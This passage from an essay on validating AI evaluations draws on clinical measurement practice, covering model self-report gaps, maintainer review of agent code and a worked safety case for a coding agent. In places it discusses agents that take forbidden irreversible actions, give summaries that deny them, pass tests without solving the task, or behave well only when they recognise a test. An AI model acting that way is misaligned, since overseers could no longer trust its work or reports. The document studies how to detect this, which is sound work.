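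In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that fails a spatial puzzle given as a picture may therefore have misread the picture, so evaluators should also give it the puzzle in words.

### From the test to everyday life

In *Ecological Validity of Walking Capacity Tests in Multiple Sclerosis* (Stellmann, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2015), 28 people with the disease wore motion sensors for a week. They walked for six minutes without a break only 0.35 times a day, or about once every three days, compared with 2.61 times a day for two-minute walks.

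A mobility test may not predict how well people get about in daily life. *On the use of wearable sensors as mobility biomarkers* reports that the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, accepts that what patients can do in a test, what they do in the real world and how they perceive their own mobility are distinct and may not correlate. For a coding agent, the equivalents would be its benchmark score, the record of its work for customers and those customers' opinions of it.

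Researchers can test the link by making predictions in advance. *Testing the construct validity of real-world digital mobility outcomes in multiple sclerosis* describes a study of 556 people who wore a sensor on the lower back for a week. The researchers predicted how 24 measures of everyday walking would relate to established measures, including the timed 25-foot walk, and 19 did so as predicted. They also confirmed that the measures did not track blood pressure, which has little to do with walking. AI evaluators could likewise predict how benchmark scores will relate to results in deployment, and name something the scores should not track, such as answer length.

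So far, the link between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is often weak. Code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unfit to merge into a real project. In physics, Chandra and colleagues report that agents working alone had not yet produced a notable breakthrough, despite Astra's near-perfect score. They point out that physicists first have to build a theory, ask the right question of it and turn that question into a calculation. Their benchmark covers only the work that follows those steps, just as the six-minute walk test measures only part of what people use their legs for.

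The Multi-luminance Mobility Test suited its purpose better from the start, because its developers designed it for trials of a gene therapy for an inherited eye disease that makes it hard to see in dim light. Patients follow arrows around a small obstacle course at up to seven light levels, from about as dim as a nightlight to as bright as an office. They pass a level if they finish within three minutes and make few mistakes, and the score depends on the dimmest level they pass.

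Kevin Weinfurt used this test in a 2022 paper to show how to build a validity argument, and the FDA cites the paper in support of its own approach. The method is to state what a score should mean, list the assumptions behind that interpretation and look for evidence on each. The table applies this method to some of the weaknesses above and adds a comparable check for a coding benchmark.

| Assumption | Support in the mobility test | Comparable check for a coding benchmark |
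|---|---|---|
| Nobody passes from memory | The course has 12 layouts | Use tasks written after the model's training |
| The scorer's hopes don't affect the result | Masked graders score videos of each attempt | Use automatic tests that engineers have checked for faults |
| The score reflects the intended ability | Patients repeat the course in brighter light | Give the same task in a different format or scaffold |
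| The task matters outside the test | Patients have to get about in dim places | Compare scores with the work that real projects accept |

The third assumption matters most for a walking test meant to measure sight. *Functional vision tests as clinical trial outcome measures in ophthalmology* describes a study in which ten patients with related eye diseases walked a similar course. In bright enough light, they finished about as quickly as people with normal sight, so slow walking could not explain their difficulties in the dark. Their results correlated with their sensitivity to light but not with their ability to read an eye chart, so an eye chart alone would not have revealed the problem.

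In the main trial of the gene therapy, treated patients improved by an average of 1.8 light levels after a year, compared with 0.2 in the control group. This was strong evidence that the treatment worked. But 13 of the 20 treated patients passed at the dimmest level, so the test could not measure any further improvement in them. A trial comparing two effective treatments would need a darker course.

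## When different sources disagree about the same model

The four types of measure can give conflicting results about the same model. A model may describe itself as cautious while people who read its answers find it reckless, and a coding agent may pass every test with code that nobody wants to use. One of the measures may be wrong, or both may accurately measure different things. Psychologists had similar problems with personality tests, and in 1959 two of them published a method for interpreting conflicting scores.

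### Whether scores follow the trait or the method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out that every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. A model's score on a questionnaire about caution may reflect how cautious the model is, but it also reflects how the model tends to fill in questionnaires. Measuring one trait by one method can't separate these two influences, so Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and calculating the correlation between every pair of scores.

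Suppose an evaluator measures caution and verbosity in 40 models, using both a questionnaire and human ratings of the models' answers. The table gives invented correlations across the models, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Self-report: caution | Self-report: verbosity | Raters: caution | Raters: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: caution | (0.95) | | | |
| Self-report: verbosity | 0.60 | (0.95) | | |
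| Raters: caution | 0.15 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Raters: verbosity | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.75) |

The two measures of caution correlate at only 0.15. That is barely higher than the 0.10 and 0.12 between scores that share neither a trait nor a method, so there is almost no sign that they measure the same thing. Self-reported caution correlates much more strongly with self-reported verbosity (0.60), so the score seems to depend more on the method than on the trait.

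The two measures of verbosity agree more closely, with a correlation of 0.45. This is well above 0.10 and 0.12, and also above the 0.20 between the raters' scores for different traits. But it is below the 0.60 within the questionnaire, so self-reported verbosity probably reflects both actual verbosity and a general tendency in how models describe themselves.

Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to relate to one another in the same way whichever method is used. Checking this requires at least three traits.

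Campbell and Fiske found that real data rarely met all their requirements for validating a measure. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of honesty correlated at 0.12. Perhaps children who liked a classmate rated them highly on everything. The word test also had very low reliability (0.28 for courtesy and 0.38 for honesty), which limited how strongly it could correlate with any other measure.

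### A study of 25 models

Many earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people, so the traits they asked about might explain why the answers predicted behavior poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

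The 25 models came from 17 developers. Each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Most items were statements to rate from 1 to 5. Contreras looked for groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models, and found five:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the topic
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
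- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help.

The questionnaire was reliable. For every trait, the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with their scores from the last 15.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday user requests, four for each trait, and collected five answers to each from every model, for a total of 2,500 answers. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated them on all five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, which gave a median of 37 ratings per model. Software also counted words, disclaimers and other features of the text.

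| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Humans and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports bore little relation to what humans saw (average 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

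Guardedness is the most striking case, because human raters and judges agreed most about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the human raters placed it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

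The self-reports also show the pattern that Campbell and Fiske warned about, in which different traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at −0.63 with self-reported boldness, which is stronger than any correlation between a self-report and human ratings of the same trait.

The software counts gave similar results. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (r = 0.12). However, a count can be objective and still measure the wrong thing. Contreras had expected phrases associated with refusal to indicate guardedness, but models that used more of them got lower human ratings for guardedness (r = −0.42). The count had apparently picked up polite deflections, and Contreras disregarded it.

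Most of the 20 requests gave a model little reason to be guarded, which is a weakness of the design. On the four requests that called for caution, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated guardedness rose to 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.62). Contreras treats this as a hypothesis to test, because it rests on only six to nine ratings per model and because the correlation for responsiveness turned negative on the same four requests. The result is still a reason to repeat the study with more requests of this kind before concluding that models' reports of their own guardedness are worthless.

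### Correcting for unreliability

If human ratings contain a lot of random error, even a perfect questionnaire can't correlate perfectly with them. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For verbosity, the questionnaire's reliability is close enough to 1 to leave out of the correction. The human ratings have a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire could be expected to correlate with them at no more than √0.31, or about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, so the corrected one is 0.40 ÷ 0.56, or about 0.71.

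Self-reported verbosity may therefore be much more accurate than it first appears. For guardedness, the same calculation gives −0.14 ÷ √0.62, or about −0.18, so random error in the ratings can't explain the low correlation.

The correction makes an estimate larger but no more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, and a correlation can't exceed 1. The reliability of 0.31 is also an estimate, based on 25 models, so even this range omits some uncertainty. The correction is most useful for checking whether noise could account for a disagreement.

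### When two sources share a bias

For responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The lower correlation suggests that the questionnaire didn't work, but an evaluator without the human ratings might have concluded that it did.

One possible explanation is that models and judges have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Suppose every score is a weighted sum of a model's actual responsiveness, its style (how much it sounds like a typical assistant) and random error. If these three components are unrelated and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two sources is the product of their weights on responsiveness plus the product of their weights on style. The weights below are invented.

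| Source | Weight on responsiveness | Weight on assistant style |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Model judge | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Human rater | 0.85 | 0 |

The correlation between self-report and judge is then (0.20 × 0.70) + (0.65 × 0.60) = 0.53. The correlation is 0.17 between self-report and human, and 0.60 between human and judge. These are almost exactly the correlations Contreras found. In this example, nearly three-quarters of the agreement between self-report and judge comes from style rather than responsiveness.

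Other explanations might fit too. The simplest is that all three sources reflect one common factor, with different amounts of error. If self-report, judge and human have weights *a*, *b* and *c* on that factor, none of them negative, then

self-report and human = *ac*

self-report and judge × human and judge = *ab* × *bc* = *ac* × *b*²

Since *b* can't exceed 1, the second line can't exceed the first. With a single factor, the correlation between self-report and human scores should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or 0.32 using the unrounded values. The observed correlation was only 0.18.

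But 25 models are too few to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07, so there may be no shortfall. In a separate test, self-reports agreed more closely with judges than with humans (p = 0.04), but this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing five traits. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so the 25 provide less information than 25 unrelated models would.

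An earlier version of the paper rejected the single-factor explanation. Contreras then found that some items had not been reverse-scored, and the corrected result was only suggestive.

If self-reports and judges share a bias, the usual adjustments for length would not remove it. After Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-report and judge rose to 0.67. Judges' bias towards length is easier to detect because software can count words. Their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

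Agreement between two sources is weak evidence when the same bias could affect both. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. A questionnaire and a model judge both produce their scores from language models, often with similar training, so they are less different than they look. Human ratings and records of what an agent did to a user's files are more independent checks.

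### How well people agree about one another

Low agreement between sources is also normal in psychology. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* (De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues, 2022) describes two meta-analyses of how far parents, teachers and children agree about a child's mental health. Achenbach and colleagues covered 119 studies published between 1960 and 1986 and found an average correlation of 0.28. The average was also 0.28 in a later meta-analysis of 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. At that correlation, one person's report accounts for only about 8% of the variation in another's.

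Adults' reports about themselves agree only modestly with other people's reports about them. ASEBA's *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology* gives an average correlation of 0.30 when the two questionnaires differ in content.

De Los Reyes and colleagues note that the measured effects of psychological treatments for young people range from small to large depending on who fills in the questionnaire.

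Psychologists have two main explanations for these disagreements. One is rater error. For example, a depressed parent may notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour than a teacher does. The other is that children behave differently in different settings, so a parent and a teacher can both be right. De Los Reyes and colleagues argue that the evidence favours the second explanation and want researchers to stop using statistical techniques that treat such disagreements as error.

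Achenbach and colleagues found that ratings from informants in similar roles, such as two parents, had an average correlation of 0.60. This fits the explanation based on settings, since both parents see the child at home. But parents also talk to each other about their children and may come to share a mistaken view. Agreement between a model judge and a self-report can also reflect a shared mistake.

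Two sources may also measure different concepts. Suppose a patient having chemotherapy reports severe nausea and the oncologist records it as mild. The patient may be describing how sick they felt, while the oncologist is recording that the patient could still eat and didn't need treatment. In that case both are correct, and averaging their scores would hide what each one measured.

The average of 0.09 for models is lower than any of these human figures, but it doesn't show that models know themselves less well than children do. The human studies compared hundreds or thousands of individuals and used different questions.

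AI evaluators have one advantage over child psychologists: they can give a model an identical request in several settings, while a psychologist can't have a child live the same morning both at home and at school. If the model is cautious in a chat window and careless as a coding agent, observers who saw it in different settings may disagree about it and both be right.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

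Automatic tests and human reviewers often disagree about code. Open-source maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, and they care about more than whether the code works.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how AI agents did on 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), but none of the submissions METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Working code often had too few tests, poor formatting or other quality problems.

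METR's own staff did that review, so their standards might have differed from the maintainers'. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped using. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

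To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50% after adjustment. This resembles correcting for unreliability, and it assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as a good change from a person.

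Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers may have been fussy about details, so METR also tried a more lenient standard. It counted a change as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes reached roughly that level, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

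The reasons for rejection are more useful than the size of the gap. Some changes had poor style, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't solve the problem. A complaint about style means the tests and the maintainer were assessing different things, but a change that passes the tests without solving the problem reveals a fault in the tests. Maintainers also reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix.

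METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get feedback and try again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The results can't show how large the gap is for current models.

Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainers' standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a maintainer would merge the agent's code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with maintainer-written criteria that cover style and project conventions as well as whether the code works.

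Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total. Many criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places.

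Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Cognition compared grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Version 2.0 also has larger tasks from more projects, so these drops don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the maintainers' standards. Solutions can earn partial credit, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's changes. The criteria are strict even for people. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in the originals.

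### How to diagnose a disagreement

Suppose a model judge rates an agent's code highly but the project's maintainers reject most of it. An evaluator could take the following steps before discarding either source.

1. Check the scoring. Both sources should have assessed the same version of the agent, and a high number should mean the same thing in both. Rescoring a few cases by hand would catch errors like the one in the first version of Contreras's paper.
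2. Calculate how closely the sources could agree. If the judge's reliability is 0.90 and the maintainers' is 0.40, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be mostly a problem of noise, and more maintainers per change would help.
3. Give both sources the same material. The judge may have seen only the changed lines, while the maintainers knew the whole project. If the judge becomes as critical as the maintainers once it can read the project, the disagreement came from missing information.
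4. Read the cases on which they disagree and record the reason for each. If the maintainers mostly object to style, the two sources are measuring different concepts, and the evaluator should report both scores under separate names.
5. Measure a second trait with both sources. If the judge's ratings of correctness are closer to its own ratings of clarity than to the maintainers' ratings of correctness, the judge may be giving high marks to anything that reads well.
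6. Add a source that is unlikely to share a bias with either, such as the number of bugs that users report after the code goes into use, rather than a second model judge.

Campbell and Fiske give three explanations to consider if the sources still don't agree. Perhaps neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. The third is easy to overlook with AI models. An agent could be careful about deleting files but careless about giving medical advice. No overall caution score would describe that agent well, and the evaluator would need to measure caution separately in each area.

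## Building a measurement case from several types of evidence

Disagreements between sources are easier to resolve if the evaluator wrote down in advance what each measure was for and which results would count against it. The FDA similarly asks drug sponsors for a rationale that gives reasons, each with its own evidence, for treating a score as a measure of the concept of interest.

### The eight-part rationale

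The rationale usually has eight parts, labelled A to H.

| Part | What the sponsor has to show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | This type of measure suits the concept | An account of who can observe or report the concept reliably |
| B | The measure covers every important part of the concept | Interviews with patients, or expert opinion if the concept is remote from daily life |
| C | Staff administer the measure properly | A manual, training records and spot checks during the trial |
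| D | People understand the questions or tasks as intended | Cognitive interviews and pilot tests |
| E | The scoring method suits the concept | A stated model of how answers combine, and a rule for missing answers |
| F | Other influences don't distort the scores too much | Checks for faulty recall, fatigue, expectations, practice and differences between groups |
| G | Measurement error doesn't dominate the scores | Reliability studies in stable patients |
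| H | The scores correspond to the aspect of health that matters | Correlations predicted in advance, and comparisons of groups known to differ |

A sponsor can add or drop parts to suit the measure, and one study can support several parts. For example, interviews about how patients understand a questionnaire can provide evidence for parts C, D and E.

The FDA expects more evidence for the parts of the case that are more uncertain. When patients rate their own nausea, part H needs little support because the score plainly describes something that matters to them. The timed walk needs much more support for part H, since walking fast along a corridor may not mean getting about well at home. A sponsor who submitted five reliability studies of the timed walk and nothing about daily life would have put the effort in the wrong place. AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake, because rerunning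 a test is much easier than finding out whether its scores matter.

The FDA also advises against first using a new measure in the trial meant to win approval, because by then it may be too late to learn that the measure doesn't work.

### How CLARITY-AD combined the types

Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Its main trial, CLARITY-AD, randomly assigned 1,795 people with early disease to the drug or a placebo for 18 months. The trial's single primary endpoint, given in its main report, *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, was the change in a clinician's rating called the CDR-SB. Tarawneh and Pankratz (2024), in *The search for clarity regarding “clinically meaningful outcomes” in Alzheimer disease*, sort this and the other clinical measures into the FDA's types of outcome assessment.

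| Measure | Type | Worsening with lecanemab | Worsening with placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR-SB (0 to 18) | ClinRO | 1.21 | 1.66 | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67) | 27% |
| ADCS-MCI-ADL (0 to 53) | ObsRO | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | 37% |
| ADAS-Cog14 (0 to 90) | PerfO and ClinRO | 4.14 | 5.58 | 1.44 (0.61 to 2.27) | 26% |
| ADCOMS (0 to 1.97) | Composite | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.050 (0.027 to 0.074) | 24% |

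For the CDR-SB, a clinician interviews the patient and a caregiver, then rates six areas such as memory and personal care. For the ADCS-MCI-ADL, a study partner who knows the patient well answers questions about daily activities over the past four weeks. The ADAS-Cog14 combines cognitive tests with clinicians' ratings. The trial also used brain scans as a biomarker, which showed a large fall in amyloid.

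The trial also included self-reports. Patients rated their own quality of life on two scales (Cohen, van Dyck and colleagues, 2023). Their ratings declined 49% less with lecanemab on one scale and 56% less on the other. Study partners rated their own strain from caring on the Zarit Burden Interview, which is also a self-report, and gave proxy reports of the patient's quality of life.

*Clarity AD*, an analysis of the trial's Asian participants, shows how patients' and partners' reports can differ while seeming to agree. Patients' own ratings declined 23.7% less with lecanemab than with placebo, and their partners' proxy ratings declined 23.3% less. In points, these differences were 0.18 and 0.56, and neither was statistically significant. Dividing each by its percentage implies that patients on placebo reported a decline of about 0.8 points, while their partners reported about 2.4. Patients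 may have lost insight into their condition, or partners' own distress may have affected their answers.

The four results in the table are also less independent than they look. The ADCOMS takes six of its 12 items from the CDR and four from the ADAS-Cog, so it was almost certain to agree with them. The same partner may provide information for both the CDR-SB and the ADCS-MCI-ADL. Reactions to the infusion affected 26.4% of patients on lecanemab and 7.4% on placebo, so some families may have guessed which treatment the patient was getting, and a hopeful partner could have influenced both scores. Hope is less likely to improve a patient's recall of a word list, which is part of the ADAS-Cog14. The ADAS-Cog14 therefore supports the primary result better than the ADCOMS does.

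Part H has caused the most argument. The CDR-SB moves in steps of at least half a point, and Tarawneh and Pankratz argue that one step can matter a lot in early disease. In the memory category, one step can separate slight forgetfulness from memory loss that interferes with daily life. But the average difference was 0.45 points, just under one step, and its confidence interval extends down to 0.23. That average could also mean that 30% of patients worsened by 1.5 points less and the rest got no benefit. Tarawneh and Pankratz therefore want future trials to set thresholds in advance and report how many individuals cross them.

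They also suggest expressing the benefit as time saved. If decline was steady, the placebo group reached the lecanemab group's final level after about 13 months, so the drug delayed decline by about five months over the 18-month trial. A five-month delay is easier to understand than a 0.45-point difference, but people can still disagree about whether it justifies the risks and burden of treatment, and *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* argues that it doesn't.

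### A worked case for a coding agent

A similar case for an AI system might start with the claim that a coding agent will not take irreversible actions beyond its instructions. The figures in this example are illustrative.

No finite test can show that something never happens, so a company that wants to make this claim first has to restate it as a rate, such as fewer than 1 in 2,000 sessions. It then states the context of use:

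- Agent: one fixed version of the model, with a fixed scaffold and system prompt.
- Setting: the company's code and test servers, with no access to customers' live data.
- Users: 150 engineers who already know the agent.
- Procedure: sessions of up to four hours in which nobody approves each step.
- Decision: whether to give the agent the same access across the whole company.

An action is irreversible if the company can't undo it within a working day. It goes beyond the instructions if neither the user's request nor company policy allows it. During the pilot, a software gate holds any command on a list of potentially irreversible actions until an engineer has reviewed it, so the company can count attempts without suffering the damage.

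The next table follows the FDA's format for setting out measures and endpoints.

| Aspect that matters | Concept of interest | Type | Instrument | Score | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody permanently loses work, data or money because of the agent | Attempts at forbidden irreversible actions in real work | Recorded behaviour (primary) | Pilot log and gate | Whether a session contains a confirmed attempt | Share of 20,000 sessions |
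| | Attempts under temptation | Task performance (supporting) | 600 unpublished scenarios | Whether a run contains an attempt | Share of the 600 |
| | Whether a held action broke the instructions | Expert rating (supporting) | Review by two engineers | Yes or no | Share of held actions that broke them |
| | Accuracy of the agent's account | Self-report (supporting) | End-of-session summary, checked against the log | Whether it mentions each held action | Share mentioned |

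Recorded behaviour is the primary type because it comes from real tasks and users. The scenarios include temptations that might take years to arise in ordinary work, but the agent may recognise them as tests. Expert ratings are necessary because a script can't always determine what the instructions allowed. The agent's assurance that it is careful would be poor evidence for the rate. Its summaries are still worth checking, since people can respond sooner to damage that the agent discloses.

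Before the pilot starts, the company also states what would defeat the claim:

- Five or more pilot sessions contain a confirmed attempt. With four, the 95% upper bound is about 9.2 per 20,000 sessions, just under the limit of 10. With five, it is 10.5.
- Two or more of the 600 scenarios contain an attempt, which would put the upper bound above 1%.
- A summary denies a forbidden action that the log shows.

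If sessions are independent, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would meet the first condition about 95% of the time.

The weakest point in the case is that the gate's list may be incomplete. If engineers read 1,000 sessions in which the gate held nothing and find no missed attempts, the upper bound on missed attempts is still about 0.3%, or 60 sessions in 20,000, which is six times the limit. They would need to read about 6,000 sessions to bring this bound alone down to the limit of 1 in 2,000. The company could instead plant known irreversible commands and count how many the gate catches, but this would test only actions that somebody had thought of.

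### Parts A to E of the agent's case

Part A is fairly easy to support because a log records every command. The FDA's form is awkward to apply, though, because it calls for one assessment type per measure, and here what is counted from the log depends on an expert's rating.

Part B is harder than in most drug trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators usually know where to look for a drug's harms, and have standard ways to measure common ones such as liver damage. A coding agent could do something irreversible that nobody put on the list, such as destroying the only key to an encrypted archive. Incident reports and outside testers can add to the list, but nobody can know when it is complete.

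For part C, a script can give every run identical instructions, which a clinic cannot guarantee. But one mistake in the set-up can affect every run. For example, a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models internet access during exercises that were supposed to be offline.

Part D requires the agent to understand its limits. If the policy lets it delete "temporary files" and it interprets the phrase more broadly than the company does, the count partly measures how vague the policy is. The company could ask fresh copies of the agent which of 100 sample actions the policy allows. Correct answers would show that the agent can interpret the policy when asked, but not that it does so during a task.

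For part E, the FDA distinguishes two common ways of combining items into a score. In a reflective model, one underlying condition causes all the answers, so the items should correlate. For example, weak legs make it hard both to walk a block and to climb stairs. In a composite model, the items together define the concept and need not correlate. For example, washing, dressing and eating make up basic daily activities.

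Irreversible actions fit the composite model better. An agent that deletes files freely may never publish private code. The company doesn't need to show that a single trait of recklessness causes both, but it must justify treating them as equally serious. Sponsors can ask patients how important each daily activity is, but engineers and customers may disagree about whether losing files is worse than exposing private code.

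Missing data can also mislead. The FDA warns against assuming that a patient who walks easily across a bedroom could jog several blocks just as easily. If long sessions are more likely to crash, counting a crashed session as free of attempts would be a similar mistake.

### Part F when developers train on the scores

The FDA lists influences that often distort scores, including expectations and practice. AI developers can also distort scores by adjusting a model until it scores well, which the list doesn't cover because nobody can do this to a patient. Developers can do it deliberately, by training the model on the test, or unintentionally, by keeping whichever version scores best.

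Selection alone can make a measured misbehavior rate too low. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of an agent, each of which misbehaves in 2% of scenarios, and tests each on 200 scenarios. On average, a version will misbehave four times. But if the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one version will misbehave no more than once. If the developer releases the version with the best result, its measured rate would then be 0.5% or less, at most a quarter of the true rate. On 200 new scenarios, that version would misbehave four times on average.

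Held-out tests can therefore correct this fault, provided that the developer doesn't use their results to choose among versions. Some evidence suggests that fresh items expose inflated scores. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a study in which image classifiers did worse on newly collected images than on the established ImageNet test, though the new images may also have differed in other ways.

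Fresh scenarios don't help if the model has learned what tests look like in general. Developers can also keep a whole source of evidence out of training. Some support for this comes from two small runs at Google, one with the written reasoning exposed to training and one with it hidden. In the coding-agent case, the developer could agree never to train on the gate's decisions. The company would have to trust the developer on this unless it could inspect the training.

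### Part G when the model keeps changing

Test-retest reliability requires stable patients. The FDA wants sponsors to define "stable" in advance, and to look for another way to show reliability if stable patients are hard to find.

A locked version of a model is more stable than any patient, because its weights don't change between tests. But once the provider releases an update, the evidence describes a model that nobody uses any more. A new system prompt or an extra tool can have a similar effect. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients only because they all took the same drug. Sessions from three versions of an agent may not belong in one count. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 crossed the boundary at very different rates.

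The company could insist on a locked version, but it would miss security fixes, and the provider may eventually withdraw that version. It could also re-test after each update. Mukundan and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which changes require new validation and who may suspend use.

A short re-test provides little evidence about how often rare events occur. Suppose the company runs 2,000 sessions with an updated agent. It should expect one attempt if the true rate is still 1 in 2,000, and three if the update has tripled the rate. Even at the tripled rate, there is a 20% chance that it will see one or none. The 600 scenarios are more informative per run, so the company could repeat them on both the old and new versions, then widen access to the new version in stages.

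Companies don't always keep promises to re-test later, even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies. The company should therefore make access for each new version depend on completing the re-test.

### Part H and who decides what matters

In a drug trial, the person being measured is usually also the person the treatment is meant to help, so patients are the obvious people to ask which aspects of health matter. When a coding agent is evaluated, the agent is measured, but its mistakes harm engineers, customers and the company, who may have different priorities. Managers may worry most about lost working time, and customers about private data becoming public.

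*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that evaluators find out what matters before choosing metrics. Evaluators use interviews, workshops and documents to gather the views of people who will adopt, use or be affected by a system. They then turn these concerns into defined constructs, match each construct to something observable, and record the result in a Context Brief.

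Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants AI to help screen applicants for safety-critical jobs. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity. Another concern, that the tool shifts liability onto frontline workers, becomes a question about accountability. The tool's accuracy score would measure neither. The process doesn't resolve conflicts between people who want incompatible things, so someone still needs the authority to decide and should record the objections.

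Part H also requires evidence that the scores track the outcome. The company could predict that engineers will report lost work more often after sessions with confirmed attempts, then record their reports for a month after each session. For known-groups evidence, it could run the scenarios on an older agent known to have caused damage. The FDA recommends choosing groups that really differ, rather than splitting subjects at an arbitrary point such as the median.

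### Rules for combining types

The simplest rule is to require an agent to pass every test. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the agent passes all three only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 15% of the time the agent recognises all three as tests and behaves well throughout. If its overall chance of passing each test is still 20%, it passes all three about 15% of the time, so the second and third tests add little protection. The rule also rejects more safe agents than a single test would. If each test wrongly fails 10% of safe agents, independently of the others, then 27% of safe agents fail at least one.

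A weighted composite reduces random error by averaging. For *k* equally reliable measures whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

error variance of the average ÷ error variance of one measure = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

With three measures and independent errors, averaging removes two-thirds of the error variance. If the errors correlate at 0.6, it removes only 27%.

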